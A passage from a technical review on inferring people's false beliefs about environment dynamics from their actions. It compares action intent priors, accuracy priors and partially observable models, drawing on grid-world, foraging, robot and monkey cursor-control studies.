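In cell 3 of the corridor, when the goal is cell 5, a well-informed person presses right 71% of the time. Someone who has swapped the keys presses left 71% of the time. Let $x$ be the probability that the second person presses left when the plan is to go right, and $y$ the probability that they press left when the plan is to go left. Then $0.71x + 0.29y = 0.71$. Swapped keys ($x=1$, $y=0$) satisfy this equation, but so does pressing left 71% of the time whatever the plan. When the goal is cell 4, the equation becomes $0.8x + 0.2y = 0.8$, and only $x=1$, $y=0$ satisfies both equations. The simpler method therefore needs at least two tasks here, as does the action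 intent prior.

It has practical advantages, though. The program solves each planning problem only once, and there is no penalty weight to choose. The likelihood also has no misleading local peaks, because $\pi^{\text{real}}$ stays fixed while the program adjusts $g$.

The reviewer's method would have worked for both grid-world users. Each believes that the four keys cover the four directions in every cell, so they think they can go anywhere a well-informed person can. They therefore value every cell as that person does and differ only in the keys they press, so planning with their false beliefs is unnecessary.

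The two methods differ when a false belief changes the plan. Suppose someone understands the keys everywhere except in cell 4, where they think both keys lead back to cell 3. The action intent prior can represent this belief. When the goal is cell 5, the person thinks it is out of reach and presses at random, even in cell 3. When the goal is cell 4, they press right 80% of the time in cell 3, as a well-informed person would.

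The simpler method can only explain both results through the keys the person presses in cell 3, where they understand perfectly what the keys do. To fit both, the probability of pressing right when the plan calls for right would have to be nearly 1.5, which is impossible. Inverse soft Q-learning with the action intent prior avoids this problem because the person's belief about cell 4 affects the value of moving there.

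Neither method can account for the user who ignores inertia. With the point at 0.45 and moving right by 0.06, a well-informed person would press left whether the target was at 0.40 or 0.55. This user presses left for 0.40 and right for 0.55, so no fixed substitution between keys describes their behaviour.

### Confused buttons and slips of the hand

Another NIPS reviewer found $f$ hard to interpret and took it to describe the error between the action a person wants and the one they take. That error could come from a false belief about the buttons or from a slip of the hand.

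In *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) measured people's beliefs about an interface separately from their errors in operating it. Their ten participants steered a simulated robot with a sip-and-puff device, which people with severe motor impairments operate by breathing through a straw. Hard and soft sips and puffs gave four signals for four commands. In one test, participants saw a picture of a command and chose the matching breath, which showed what they thought each signal did. In the other, they saw the name of a breath, such as "Soft Puff", and tried to produce it, which showed how often their breath differed from the one they intended.

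An observer who has only a log of signals could easily confuse a slip in execution with a false belief about what a signal does. If 30% of the puffs a person means to be soft come out hard, a program that uses the action intent prior may infer that the person believes a hard puff does what a soft one does. Gopinath and colleagues make a related criticism, that Reddy and colleagues' work attributes every poor command to a mismatch between the internal and real dynamics.

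Corrections based on the two measured maps significantly improved the participants' success rate and shortened their trials. This is better evidence for measuring slips than for measuring beliefs. The participants had to repeat the command training until they reached a minimum proficiency, so few of them could have been badly confused about the commands by the time they steered the robot.

### Finding out whether the prior suits an interface

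The observer can also ask people what they expect. Li, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning User-Preferred Mappings for Intuitive Robot Control*, showed ten volunteers a movement of a robot arm and asked which joystick input they would use to produce it. Each volunteer answered between 7 and 30 of these questions, depending on the task. To fill in the rest of the mapping between inputs and movements, the program assumed that a larger input causes a larger movement, that opposite inputs undo each other, and that the same input has similar effects in nearby states. In simulations with few answers, models that used at least one of these assumptions did about twice as well as a model with none.

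The third assumption would help with confusions that vary gradually or differ only between large regions. In the grid world, it would suit a user whose confusion differs only between the top and bottom halves, although it would not hold at the boundary. It would not suit a user whose confusion in each cell is unrelated to that in the other cells.

Li and colleagues base their assumptions on what people expect from a controller, while the action intent prior comes from what the controller does. A prior based on people's expectations can therefore allow a belief that the action intent prior forbids, such as that of the user who ignores inertia. Starting from rest, this user expects a right press to move the point 0.01 to the right and a left press to bring it back, so they expect opposite inputs to cancel. In reality, the two presses leave the point 0.01 to the right of where it started.

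To test the action intent prior, an observer can put the system in a range of states, including fast-moving ones, let the person make a short series of presses, and hide the result. The person then marks where they think the object will be, and the observer compares the marks with the real results of every series of presses of the same length. This is better than showing people real movements and asking them to choose an input, which is not enough because someone can match every movement to a button without revealing that they normally expect something else.

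If the marks cluster around the real results, even for the wrong buttons, the prior is suitable. If they lie further away than the person's ordinary pointing error, the prior excludes what the person believes. In the navigation task, suppose the point is at 0.50 and moving right by 0.10 per step. After any two presses, its real position will be between 0.69 and 0.71. The user who ignores inertia would mark 0.58 after two left presses, which is too far off to be a pointing error. A single press would be a much weaker test, because the real and expected positions would differ by at most 0.01.

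People who find marking positions awkward could compare short clips instead. *RENEW* (2026) proposes learning dynamics from people's judgements about which of two clips is more realistic. It warns against asking which clip they prefer, because someone who wants to solve a maze may prefer one in which the character passes through a wall. For the navigation task, the clips should include one in which the point stops dead, because people who expect this could not show it by choosing among real outcomes.

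Hiding the results also keeps people from learning during the test. A NIPS reviewer raised the possibility of collecting the demonstrations this way too, by asking for an action in each state without showing its result.

Stated expectations can still differ from the ones people act on, as Smith and colleagues found with the pendulum, so the observer should also check the prior against recorded actions. The observer can fit $f$ to one group of tasks, with at least as many tasks as there are actions, and then predict the person's presses on a different group that passes through the same states. If the person has only confused the buttons, the predictions should still be accurate, because the confusion does not depend on the goal. But for the user who ignores inertia, an $f$ fitted to targets just ahead of a fast-moving point would treat the right key as meaning left, and so would predict left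 presses for targets further ahead, where the user still presses right.

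## Priors on how accurate the person's model is

The action intent prior is a hard restriction, because it either allows a belief or rules it out. A softer approach is to penalise a belief more heavily the further it is from reality. The observer can then still infer a large misconception, but needs more evidence for it than for a small one. The penalty makes the inference more accurate when the person's model is nearly right and less accurate when it is badly wrong. For a single believed quantity, a short calculation shows exactly how wrong the belief must be before the penalty does harm.

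### When leaning toward reality helps

Suppose an observer wants to know how far a pupil expects the dynaturtle to travel in the second after a kick. The real distance is $r$ and the pupil expects $r+b$, so $b$ is the pupil's error. The pupil marks the distance on the screen $n$ times, and the marks scatter around $r+b$ with variance $\sigma^2$.

The observer could simply average the marks to get $\bar{x}$, which is correct on average and has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2/n$. Or they could add $k$ imaginary marks at the real distance, which gives the estimate

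$$\hat{m} = \frac{n\,\bar{x} + k\,r}{n+k}.$$

The imaginary marks pull the estimate away from the pupil's belief by $kb/(n+k)$ on average. They also reduce the effect of the scatter, because the noisy average now has a weight of only $n/(n+k)$. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so the prior helps when

$$\frac{k^2b^2 + n\sigma^2}{(n+k)^2} < \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $n(n+k)^2$ gives $nk^2b^2 + n^2\sigma^2 < \sigma^2(n^2 + 2nk + k^2)$. The $n^2\sigma^2$ terms cancel, and dividing by $nk^2$ leaves

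$$b^2 < \sigma^2\left(\frac{2}{k} + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

With 25 real marks, 25 imaginary ones and $\sigma = 1$ centimetre, the prior helps if the pupil's error is below about 0.35 centimetres.

| Pupil's error $b$ | Mean squared error, no prior | With $k = 25$ | With $k = 4$ | Estimate fixed at the real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.030 | 0.04 |
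| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.0725 | 0.034 | 0.25 |

The best weight is $k = \sigma^2/b^2$, regardless of the number of marks. This gives 25 for an error of 0.2 and 4 for an error of 0.5, so a weak prior slightly improves the estimate of even a badly mistaken pupil's belief.

The observer doesn't know $b$, since it depends on the belief they are trying to find. But if they have measured other people's errors, they can use the average of $b^2$ in the same formula. Suppose half the pupils in a class have no error and the other half are off by 0.5. The average of $b^2$ is 0.125, so the best weight is 8. With 25 marks each, the mean squared error of the estimate is then 0.023 for the pupils who are right and 0.038 for those who are wrong, both lower than the 0.04 without a prior. A weight of 25 would give 0.01 and 0.0725, which average slightly more than 0.04.

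Experience alone does not justify putting a large weight on the assumption that a person's model is accurate. If Anderson and colleagues are right that false beliefs explain the poor choices of elite tennis servers, those beliefs have persisted despite years of practice and very large prizes.

When people tend to be wrong in the same direction, the observer can centre the prior on the usual misconception instead of on reality. Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths's method allows this. The inequality still holds, but $b$ is now the distance from the usual misconception.

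An ordinary prior does less harm as data accumulate. If the pupil who is off by 0.5 makes 2,500 marks and $k$ stays at 25, the mean squared error is about 0.00042 with the prior and 0.0004 without it. More data does not reduce the harm from a hard restriction that excludes the pupil's belief. If an observer assumes that the pupil expects the real distance, the mean squared error is 0.25 however many marks the pupil makes.

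Economists' assumption of rational expectations is this kind of restriction. Rawat and Rust point out that some methods make this assumption without stating it. "Model-free" inverse reinforcement learning uses the recorded next states directly instead of specifying any dynamics, so it assumes that the person expected what happened. This is the strictest assumption available about the person's beliefs, even if the observer chose the method to avoid making any.

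At the other extreme, if the observer has no marks, the estimate is $r$ whatever the pupil believes. In a full dynamics model, the prior alone often determines parts of the estimate in this way, because people never visit some states and some different beliefs lead to the same actions.

### Learning rewards and dynamics at the same time

A full dynamics model has many entries, and the observer usually has only the person's actions from which to infer them. An early method for this harder case came from work on programs that must learn what an expert wants without a reliable model of the environment. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) point out that experts mostly choose good actions in good places, so their demonstrations contain few records of what happens after other actions or in other places.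 The expert's choices can fill some of these gaps. For example, if an expert keeps taking a long road around a forest, steps through the forest probably often fail.

Their general formulation has three unknowns, which are the expert's reward $R$, the expert's internal dynamics $T$ and the real dynamics $T^{\text{real}}$. The program looks for the values that maximise

$$\sum_{(s,a,s')} \bigl[\log \pi(a|s) + \log T^{\text{real}}(s'|s,a)\bigr].$$

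The policy $\pi$ depends on what the expert wants and believes, while the recorded next states depend on the real dynamics. At each step, the program solves the soft Bellman equation and adjusts the unknowns with the same kind of gradient that Wei and colleagues later used. Herman and colleagues prove that the iterations for the Q-values and for their gradients each converge to a unique solution.

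This formula does not link the expert's beliefs to reality. In their experiment, however, Herman and colleagues assumed that the expert knew the real dynamics. They therefore treated $T$ and $T^{\text{real}}$ as one model, which had to fit both the expert's actions and the state transitions that followed.

The simulated expert crossed a map made from a satellite image. On open ground, a step went the intended way 80% of the time and slipped to one side 20% of the time. In the forest, only 30% of steps succeeded. The program had to learn 45 numbers for the dynamics and two weights for the reward. It needed far fewer demonstrations than two other methods that estimated the dynamics from the recorded steps alone, and its estimate of the dynamics was more accurate. Its learned reward and dynamics also gave better predictions when transferred to a second map.

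These gains depend on the expert being right about the forest. If the expert had overestimated the danger, the program would have treated their caution as evidence about the terrain. Herman and colleagues leave separating the expert's beliefs from reality to future work.

### A weight on accuracy

Wei and colleagues make the link between beliefs and reality adjustable. Their accuracy prior rewards internal dynamics that give a high probability to what really happened. With $N$ recorded steps, the program solves

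$$\max_{R,\,T}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(s,a,s')} \bigl[\log \pi(a|s) + \lambda \log T(s'|s,a)\bigr],$$

where $\pi$ is the softmax policy of someone with reward $R$ and internal dynamics $T$. The weight $\lambda$ represents how accurate the observer thinks the expert's model is.

Wei and colleagues compare Herman and colleagues' earlier method to a version of their own with $\lambda$ close to zero. The comparison fits the earlier method's general formulation, which has separate models for beliefs and reality, but not the experiment, where a single shared model makes the objective identical to that of Wei and colleagues with $\lambda = 1$.

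The pupil at the dynaturtle's corner is an example of how the weight $\lambda$ affects a false belief. The pupil kicked sideways seven times in ten, and every kick missed. If the reward is known and the pupil assigns probability $p$ to a kick hitting the target, each miss adds $\lambda\log(1-p)$ to the total.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Inferred $p$ | Predicted share of kicks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 70% |
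| 0.1 | 0.87 | 59% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 31% |
| 5 or more | 0 | 2% |

At $\lambda = 1$, the answer is a compromise that matches neither the pupil nor the dynaturtle.

Even unlimited demonstrations don't recover a biased person's model under a fixed $\lambda$, because the penalty grows as fast as the evidence. If the pupil reached the corner 10,000 times and kicked on 7,000 of them, every number in the table would be the same, since each new kick adds one more action to explain and one more miss to penalise. It is as if $k$ in the simpler example rose in step with $n$. If $k = n$, the estimate always leaves out half of the person's error.

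An ordinary prior would instead keep the total penalty fixed as attempts accumulate. If the penalty stayed at the level that gave an estimate of 0.64 after ten attempts, the estimate would rise to 0.95 after a thousand. With the objective above, the observer can get the same effect by making $\lambda$ inversely proportional to the number of recorded steps. A fixed total penalty is easier to justify, because watching a mistaken person for longer is no reason to think them more accurate.

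The logarithm also causes a problem when a pupil is certain of an outcome. A pupil who is certain that a kick will hit gives a miss a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single recorded miss excludes that belief at any positive $\lambda$. An observer would need to add some uncertainty to the deterministic internal dynamics that Reddy and colleagues use before combining them with this prior.

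When the actions fit two beliefs equally well, the accuracy prior can also favour the wrong one. In the five-cell corridor, a person who thinks the left and right keys are swapped behaves exactly like one who thinks that pressing left in cell 3 makes them jump to the goal about half the time and otherwise moves them to cell 2. In reality, pressing left there moves them to cell 2. If the first person allows a 1% chance that a key works normally, they give this result a probability of 0.01, while the second gives it about 0.48. With $\lambda = 1$, each recorded left press in cell 3 favours the jump by a factor of about 48. Both priors favour models that are close to reality, but the action intent prior favours the swapped keys because it measures closeness by which buttons the person confuses, rather than by how often their predictions fail.

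### Overoptimistic and pessimistic models

The corner was simple because the observer knew the reward. Wei and colleagues infer the reward too, and any dynamics can fit a person's actions under some reward. If the program changes the internal dynamics from $T$ to $T'$, it can keep every soft Q-value the same by changing the reward from $R$ to

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}\bigl[T'(s'|s,a) - T(s'|s,a)\bigr]V(s').$$

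At the corner, a pupil who expects to hit the target and score 5 points kicks as often as one who expects to miss but enjoys kicking as much as scoring 5 points.

If $\lambda$ is very small, the program makes the expert's actions more probable both by raising the reward that follows from them and by changing the dynamics so that they lead to better states. It does the opposite for the actions its own current policy would take. The resulting dynamics tend to predict outcomes that are too good for the expert's actions.

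A large $\lambda$ produces a different effect. Wei and colleagues begin with the discounted log-probability of the expert's actions, and use the fact that $\log\pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. They then replace each Q-value with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state that the internal dynamics predict. Most of the values cancel along each demonstration, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Bigr] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s_0)\bigr] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^{t+1}\Delta_t\Bigr].$$

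The averages are over the expert's real demonstrations, and $s_0$ is the starting state. The quantity $\Delta_t$ is the average value of the next state under the internal dynamics minus its average value under the real dynamics.

A large $\lambda$ forces the internal dynamics $T$ to be accurate wherever there are recorded steps, so $\Delta_t$ is close to zero and the last sum nearly disappears. The reward the expert collected does not depend on $T$, so the dynamics now affect only $V(s_0)$, the value of the best plan from the start, which is subtracted. The program can therefore improve the total by making the dynamics worse for that plan, but only where there are no recorded steps to rule this out. A policy trained on these dynamics learns to stay where the data are reliable, which is why Wei and colleagues call the method robust.

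They also prove that the size of the last sum is at most

$$\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\epsilon},$$

where $R_{\max}$ bounds the reward for one step, including a small bonus for random choice, and $\epsilon$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The bound is very loose for long plans. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, $\epsilon$ would have to be about five billionths to guarantee that the sum is below 1% of the largest possible total reward. The case for robustness therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

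This kind of pessimism helps a robot that has to act on limited data, but it is a poor guide to what the expert believes. It comes from the objective, and the demonstrations contain little or no evidence about what the expert expects in places they have never been. An observer who took the fitted model literally might mistake the pessimism for the expert's own expectation of disaster in all those places.

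### Tests with competent experts

Wei and colleagues tested how $\lambda$ changes the result on a five-by-five grid in which an expert travels from the lower left corner to the upper right. They gave the program 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each. They also ran a two-stage method, which fits the dynamics to the recorded steps and then keeps them fixed while learning the reward. The results below give each inferred reward as shares that add up to 1 over the grid. All of the true reward is at the goal.

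| Method | Share of reward at the goal | Share at the goal and the two cells beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| $\lambda = 0.001$ | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| $\lambda = 10$ | 0.41 | 0.89 |

Raising the weight from 0.001 to 0.5 made a large difference to the reward, but raising it to 10 had almost no further effect. The higher weights also reduced the number of diagonal moves, which the real grid doesn't allow, in the program's simulated journeys. With the lowest weight, the illegal moves mostly went toward the goal, as the analysis of overoptimistic dynamics predicts, while the two-stage method's illegal moves went in all directions.

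The larger tests used three simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. For each robot, the program had ten expert demonstrations and a separate set of recorded movements for learning the dynamics. Wei and colleagues tried three such sets of varying quality per robot, making nine combinations. They ran the general method and a faster version designed for large $\lambda$, and gave the accuracy term 100 times the weight of the term that adjusts the dynamics to the expert's choices.

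Wei and colleagues' methods beat the earlier ones in six of the nine combinations and came very close to the best in two more. The exception was HalfCheetah, a running robot, with a set of movements that covered little of what the expert did. They think the worst-case dynamics made the policy too cautious there. The general method did better than the faster version in seven combinations, but its training was less stable.

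In both the grid and robot experiments, the program learns from an expert whose behaviour suits the real dynamics, so a prior that pulls the inferred model toward reality also pulls it toward the right answer. In the inequality, $b$ is close to zero. The results show that the prior can produce good policies, but the experiments don't test whether false beliefs can be recovered, because the experts have none. Wei and colleagues leave the search for priors suited to biased human demonstrators to future work.

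The simulated user who ignores inertia would provide a direct test. The observer could fit that user's actions with several values of $\lambda$ and compare the inferred dynamics with the rules the user plans with. A large $\lambda$ should give the wrong dynamics, because the velocity persists in every recorded step.

### Starting from a nearly optimal planner

A false model of the dynamics is one of many possible causes of bad planning, and an observer may not know which to look for. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn a person's whole method of planning. They trained a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy, then worked backwards through it to find the reward behind new behaviour.

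They compared two assumptions that could make this possible. One version of the program starts with tasks whose rewards are known and uses them to learn how the person plans, as Reddy and colleagues do for internal dynamics. The other has no known rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. It trains the network to imitate a simulated perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. This starting point works like a soft prior, since the program can move away from it.

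The tests used random 14-by-14 grids with walls, seven squares with positive or negative rewards, and a chance of slipping sideways on each move. The overconfident demonstrators overestimated the probability of a move's most likely result and took risky short cuts. The underconfident ones underestimated it and took long detours. Other demonstrators planned only a few steps ahead or gave too much weight to immediate rewards. Each type also had a noisy version that followed a softmax rule. Shah and colleagues gave the program 8,000 policies from each demonstrator, then planned perfectly with the rewards it inferred. The scores are percentages of the best possible reward.

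| Demonstrator | Known rewards | Near-optimal start | Perfect planning assumed throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 82.1 | 86.7 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident, noisy | 79.2 | 86.3 | 7.0 |
| Underconfident | 86.7 | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| Underconfident, noisy | 91.2 | 92.4 | 86.7 |
| Tempted by nearby rewards, noisy | 98.5 | 75.8 | 52.8 |
| Average of all 12 demonstrators | 89.5 | 86.4 | 67.0 |

The near-optimal start did better than known rewards for all four demonstrators with false beliefs about the dynamics, but known rewards did much better for the noisy demonstrators who overvalued immediate rewards. These demonstrators often stop at a small reward on the way to a larger one, and a program that assumes near-optimal behaviour is likely to infer that they want the small reward. Known rewards prevent that mistake because the program has already observed such people taking smaller rewards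 when larger ones were available.

The program gained little from learning the false beliefs, so this is weaker evidence than it looks for an accuracy prior when the dynamics are wrong. For the overconfident demonstrator without noise, the program would have done as well by assuming perfect planning throughout. For the noisy one, a fixed assumption of softmax choice scored 84.1, close to the 86.3 from learning. This is probably because these demonstrators still headed for the best square, and an observer who can find that square can collect most of the reward without knowing what the person thought about slipping.

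Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning a bias is much smaller than the loss from using an approximate neural planner. For a perfect demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1, while the two learning methods scored 86.9 and 88.5. The exact planner also did very well for most of the biased demonstrators whose choices had no noise. But an exact planner is better only if its assumptions about the person are roughly right. This one assumed almost no randomness in the demonstrators' choices, and its score fell to 8.7 for the noisy overconfident demonstrator.

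Without the near-optimal start, the average score fell to 2.6 because the program could no longer distinguish a person who seeks a reward from one who avoids its opposite. But this version predicted the demonstrators' actions best. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it correctly predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near optimality. An observer who chose a prior only by how well it predicted actions would have picked the version that learned almost nothing about what the person wanted.

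## Inferring hidden beliefs, memory and perception along with the dynamics

The methods so far assume that the person can see the whole situation, so the observer always knows what the person was responding to. But a pupil who glances away from the dynaturtle may misjudge its velocity. When people can't see everything, the observer has to infer both the rules they believe and their internal state, meaning what they currently believe or remember about the situation.

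The usual framework for this is a partially observable Markov decision process. The person no longer sees the state $s$ and instead receives an observation $o$, with a probability $O(o|s,a)$ that depends on the state and the last action. Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025), in *Computational elements of natural vision*, contrast this with chess, where the position of the pieces tells a player everything about the state of the game. Human senses provide only noisy and ambiguous measurements, so people have to act on a belief $b(s)$, which gives each possible state a probability. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

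$$b'(s') \;\propto\; O(o|s',a)\sum_s T(s'|s,a)\,b(s)$$

The sum predicts the new state from the old belief, and $O$ then raises the probability of states that make the observation likely.

*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) simulates an animal that looks for food in closed boxes. In one box, food appears with a probability of 15% per time step and disappears with a probability of 5%, but the animal believes these rates are 20% and 10%. When it has just emptied the box, it is certain that there is no food inside. One step later, it puts the chance of food at 20%. If the box then shows a red light, which is twice as likely when there is food, the odds of food double from 1:4 to 2:4 and the animal's belief rises to 33%. With the real rates, it would have reached 26%.

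If the animal sees no lights at all, its belief depends only on how long it has waited.

| Steps since the animal emptied the box | Chance of food, real rates | Chance of food, animal's rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 20% |
| 3 | 37% | 44% |
| 8 | 62% | 63% |
| 20 | 74% | 67% |

The animal is too hopeful at first and too doubtful later, although its rules never change. The internal dynamics $T$ now affect behaviour in two ways, because the animal uses them both to judge the current state and to plan ahead.

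### Foraging for hidden food

Wu and colleagues' method, inverse rational control, assumes that the animal knows how the task works but may have some of its parameters wrong. It also assumes that the observer sees every cue the animal sees, so the observer can guess the animal's parameter values and use them to estimate how its beliefs changed from moment to moment. The method alternates between estimating these beliefs and adjusting the parameter values to make the recorded actions more probable.

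The simulated animal could travel between two boxes with coloured lights, press a button to open one, or rest. Each press subtracted 0.3 of a food reward, and each step of travel subtracted 0.2. The program had to infer these penalties, the rates at which the animal thought food appeared and disappeared, and how reliable it thought the colours were. After 5,000 time steps, the program's estimates were close to the values the animal used, and the beliefs it inferred correlated strongly with the animal's actual beliefs.

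The program overestimated both the animal's expectations of food and the cost of a press, and these remaining errors partly cancelled out. If food is worth 1, an animal that sees a 60% chance of food and has a press cost of 0.4 expects to gain 0.2, as does one that sees a 50% chance and has a press cost of 0.3. When Wu and colleagues simulated a second animal with the inferred numbers, it behaved very much like the original. They expect more data to reduce these errors. Even then, an observer who assumed the wrong cost for a press would probably attribute the difference to the animal's beliefs.

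Assuming that the animal understands the task is a strong prior, because it reduces a whole dynamics model to a few numbers. It also means assuming that the animal reasons about hidden states at all. *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task* describes a way to check this. Only one of two sites can provide food at any time, the active site changes at random, and even the active site sometimes provides no food. A single reward proves that the current site is active, so an animal that understands the task learns no more from ten rewards than from one. An animal that just adds up its rewards will be more reluctant to leave after ten. Inverse rational control would probably attribute this reluctance to a belief that the active site rarely changes, even if the animal has no belief about how often it changes.

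Later experiments with real monkeys support the idea that animals form expectations about hidden food. Shahidi, Franch and colleagues (2024), in *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*, let two monkeys move freely between two boxes 120 cm apart. After each reward, the next one became available at a random time and stayed available until the monkey pressed the button. The average delay ranged from 10 to 30 seconds, depending on the schedule, so a press after ten seconds had a 63% chance of being rewarded on the fastest schedule and 28% on the slowest.

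If the monkeys had learned that waiting improves their chances, a failure after a long wait should have surprised them more than a failure after a short one. Compared with rewarded presses, an unrewarded press after a short wait lengthened the next wait by 10%, and one after a long wait lengthened it by 42%. The monkeys were also more likely to try the other box after a long, unrewarded wait. Shahidi and colleagues recorded activity in the prefrontal cortex and used it to estimate how each monkey represented its waiting time and recent rewards. These estimates predicted the monkey's next choice better than the true values did, as one would expect if the monkeys acted on those representations. These results support the assumptions behind inverse rational control but do not test whether the method can recover a real animal's beliefs.

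### Steering a cursor by neural activity

In the foraging task, the observer knew what the animal had seen but not whether each press was meant to get food or to check for it. *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* (Golub, Yu and Chase, 2015) uses a task with a much clearer aim. Two monkeys moved a cursor to targets on a screen using only the activity of their motor cortex. Electrodes recorded from an average of 26 neural units in one monkey and 39 in the other, where a unit is one neuron or a few that the electrodes could not separate. The experimenters chose the formula that turned this activity into the cursor's velocity, so the observer knew the real dynamics exactly. Under this formula, each unit pushed the cursor in a fixed direction.

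The cursor's current position was the hidden part of the state, because visual information took 100 milliseconds to affect one monkey's neural activity and 133 milliseconds to affect the other's. The monkeys' commands nevertheless pointed most accurately at the target from the cursor's current position, not from where they had last seen it, so they must have been predicting its movement.

Golub and colleagues' method, internal model estimation, assumes that the monkey starts from the last cursor position it saw, uses its internal model to estimate where its commands since then have moved the cursor, and aims straight at the target from there. The method infers how the monkey thinks each unit pushes the cursor, how it thinks the cursor's velocity carries over, and where it thinks the cursor is at each moment.

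The monkeys had success rates of nearly 100%, but the cursor sometimes took a roundabout path. Golub and colleagues measured each error as the angle by which the cursor would have missed the target. When they replaced the real formula with the inferred internal model, the errors shrank by about 65% (70% for one monkey and 59% for the other). Even when the cursor took a detour, the monkey's commands usually pointed straight at the target according to its own model.

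A flexible model can shrink errors simply by fitting noise, so Golub and colleagues ran several checks:

- They calculated the errors only on trials that the program had not used for fitting. On those trials, the program predicted the cursor's movement without knowing where the target was.
- They shuffled the neural activity in a way that left every cursor movement unchanged. The program could then no longer explain the errors, although it was just as free to fit noise.
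- They simulated monkeys with correct internal models and realistic neural noise. The inferred models made these monkeys' errors larger than the real formula did, the opposite of the result with real monkeys.
- They compared the speeds that the monkeys seemed to intend with the cursor's real speeds. The program assumed nothing about speed, yet it inferred that the monkeys meant to hold the cursor steadier before each movement and to move it faster afterwards, as the task required.

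In another test, the program received only the cursor's velocity instead of the neural activity, and again it could not explain the errors. To see why, suppose in a simplified example that two neurons fire at rates $u_1$ and $u_2$, the cursor's real velocity is $u_1+u_2$, and the monkey believes that it is $2u_1$. If both neurons fire at a rate of 3, the cursor moves at 6, as intended. Rates of 5 and 1 also move it at 6, but now the monkey intended 10. An observer who sees only the cursor cannot tell the two cases apart. Most people who use a computer or a robot leave a record more like the cursor's path than the neural activity, so the program's success with neural activity may not carry over to them.

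The results depend on the assumption that the monkeys aimed straight at the target. If a monkey liked to approach targets along a slight curve, the fitted model could include a false belief about which way its neurons push the cursor, even though the monkey didn't hold that belief. The checks on new trials would not catch this mistake, because the monkey would curve its path on those too. Golub and colleagues also tried several versions of how the monkey keeps track of the cursor, and these explained the monkeys' errors about equally well. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how the monkeys thought their neurons moved the cursor than about how they predicted its position.

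### Tracking a target through noisy perception

People's perception is also noisy. Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, studied people who used a mouse to follow a blurry spot that moved at random. The observer knows where the spot was but not where the person saw it, so the program accounts for every position the person might have perceived, weighted by its probability.

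If the noise has a bell-shaped distribution, the belief update becomes a simple rule called the Kalman filter. The person predicts the spot's position, then moves their estimate part of the way toward where they see it. If they predict 10, see it at 14 and move 39% of the way, the new estimate is about 11.6.

The best share depends on how far the person thinks the spot moves relative to their perceptual error. If the spot typically moves 1 unit per step and their perceptual error is typically 2 units, the best share is 39%. If they wrongly think the spot moves only half a unit per step, they trust each new sighting less and use a share of 22%. An observer who looked only at how slowly the person followed the spot, and assumed the person knew how far it really moved, would conclude that their perceptual error was 4 units instead of 2. The scatter of the person's responses can help distinguish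 the two explanations, because blurrier vision would make their estimates more erratic.

Straub and Rothkopf compared four models, each of which includes the previous one as a special case.

| Model | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Ideal observer | Noisy perception of the target |
| Optimal actor | Noisy hand movements and noisy perception of the cursor |
| Bounded actor | A personal cost of effort |
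| Subjective actor | Possibly false beliefs about how the target moves |

Three people had tracked the spot and also taken a conventional test of how well they could judge its position. At all but the lowest contrast, the ideal observer model estimated their perceptual error at an average of 3.46 times the figure from the conventional test, compared with 2.39 times for the subjective actor model. The ideal observer model treats every delay and wobble as the result of poor vision, including those caused by unsteady hands or a wish to save effort.

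The subjective actor model also predicted the tracking data far better for all three people, even after a correction for its extra flexibility. According to the fitted model, two of them expected the spot to keep some of its velocity, although each movement was independent of the last. In a separate finger-tracking experiment, the model did best for two of three participants, while the third seemed to have accurate beliefs.

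There is less evidence for these false beliefs than for the perceptual estimates, because no separate test measured what people expected the spot to do. A person who expects the spot to keep moving will overshoot when it turns back, but so will someone whose hand is slow to stop, and the model has no term for the hand's momentum. What appears in the fitted model as a false belief about the target could therefore be a physical limitation. The remaining gap between the tracking and conventional tests also suggests that the model leaves something out. At the lowest contrast, its estimate was still 4.4 times too high, and Straub and Rothkopf suggest that people may have given up on a spot they could barely see.

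An observer who ignores effort can even mistake learning for forgetting. Rothkopf and Hayhoe describe an experiment where people watched two places on a screen for a brief event. With practice, they learned how long the events at each place lasted and adjusted where they looked. But when the events were long and easy to catch, their performance got slightly worse. An observer who assumed that people wanted only to catch events might conclude that their beliefs had become less accurate. The best explanation was that people disliked moving their eyes, and would accept a 1.55% lower chance of catching the event to avoid one extra shift of gaze. Once they knew that the events were long, they could look around less with little loss in performance.

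### Forgetting

In all these models, people remember everything they have seen. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, point out that earlier work allowed the internal model to be wrong but assumed perfect memory. Their simulated user instead knows the rules of the environment but forgets observations, then plans well with what it remembers.

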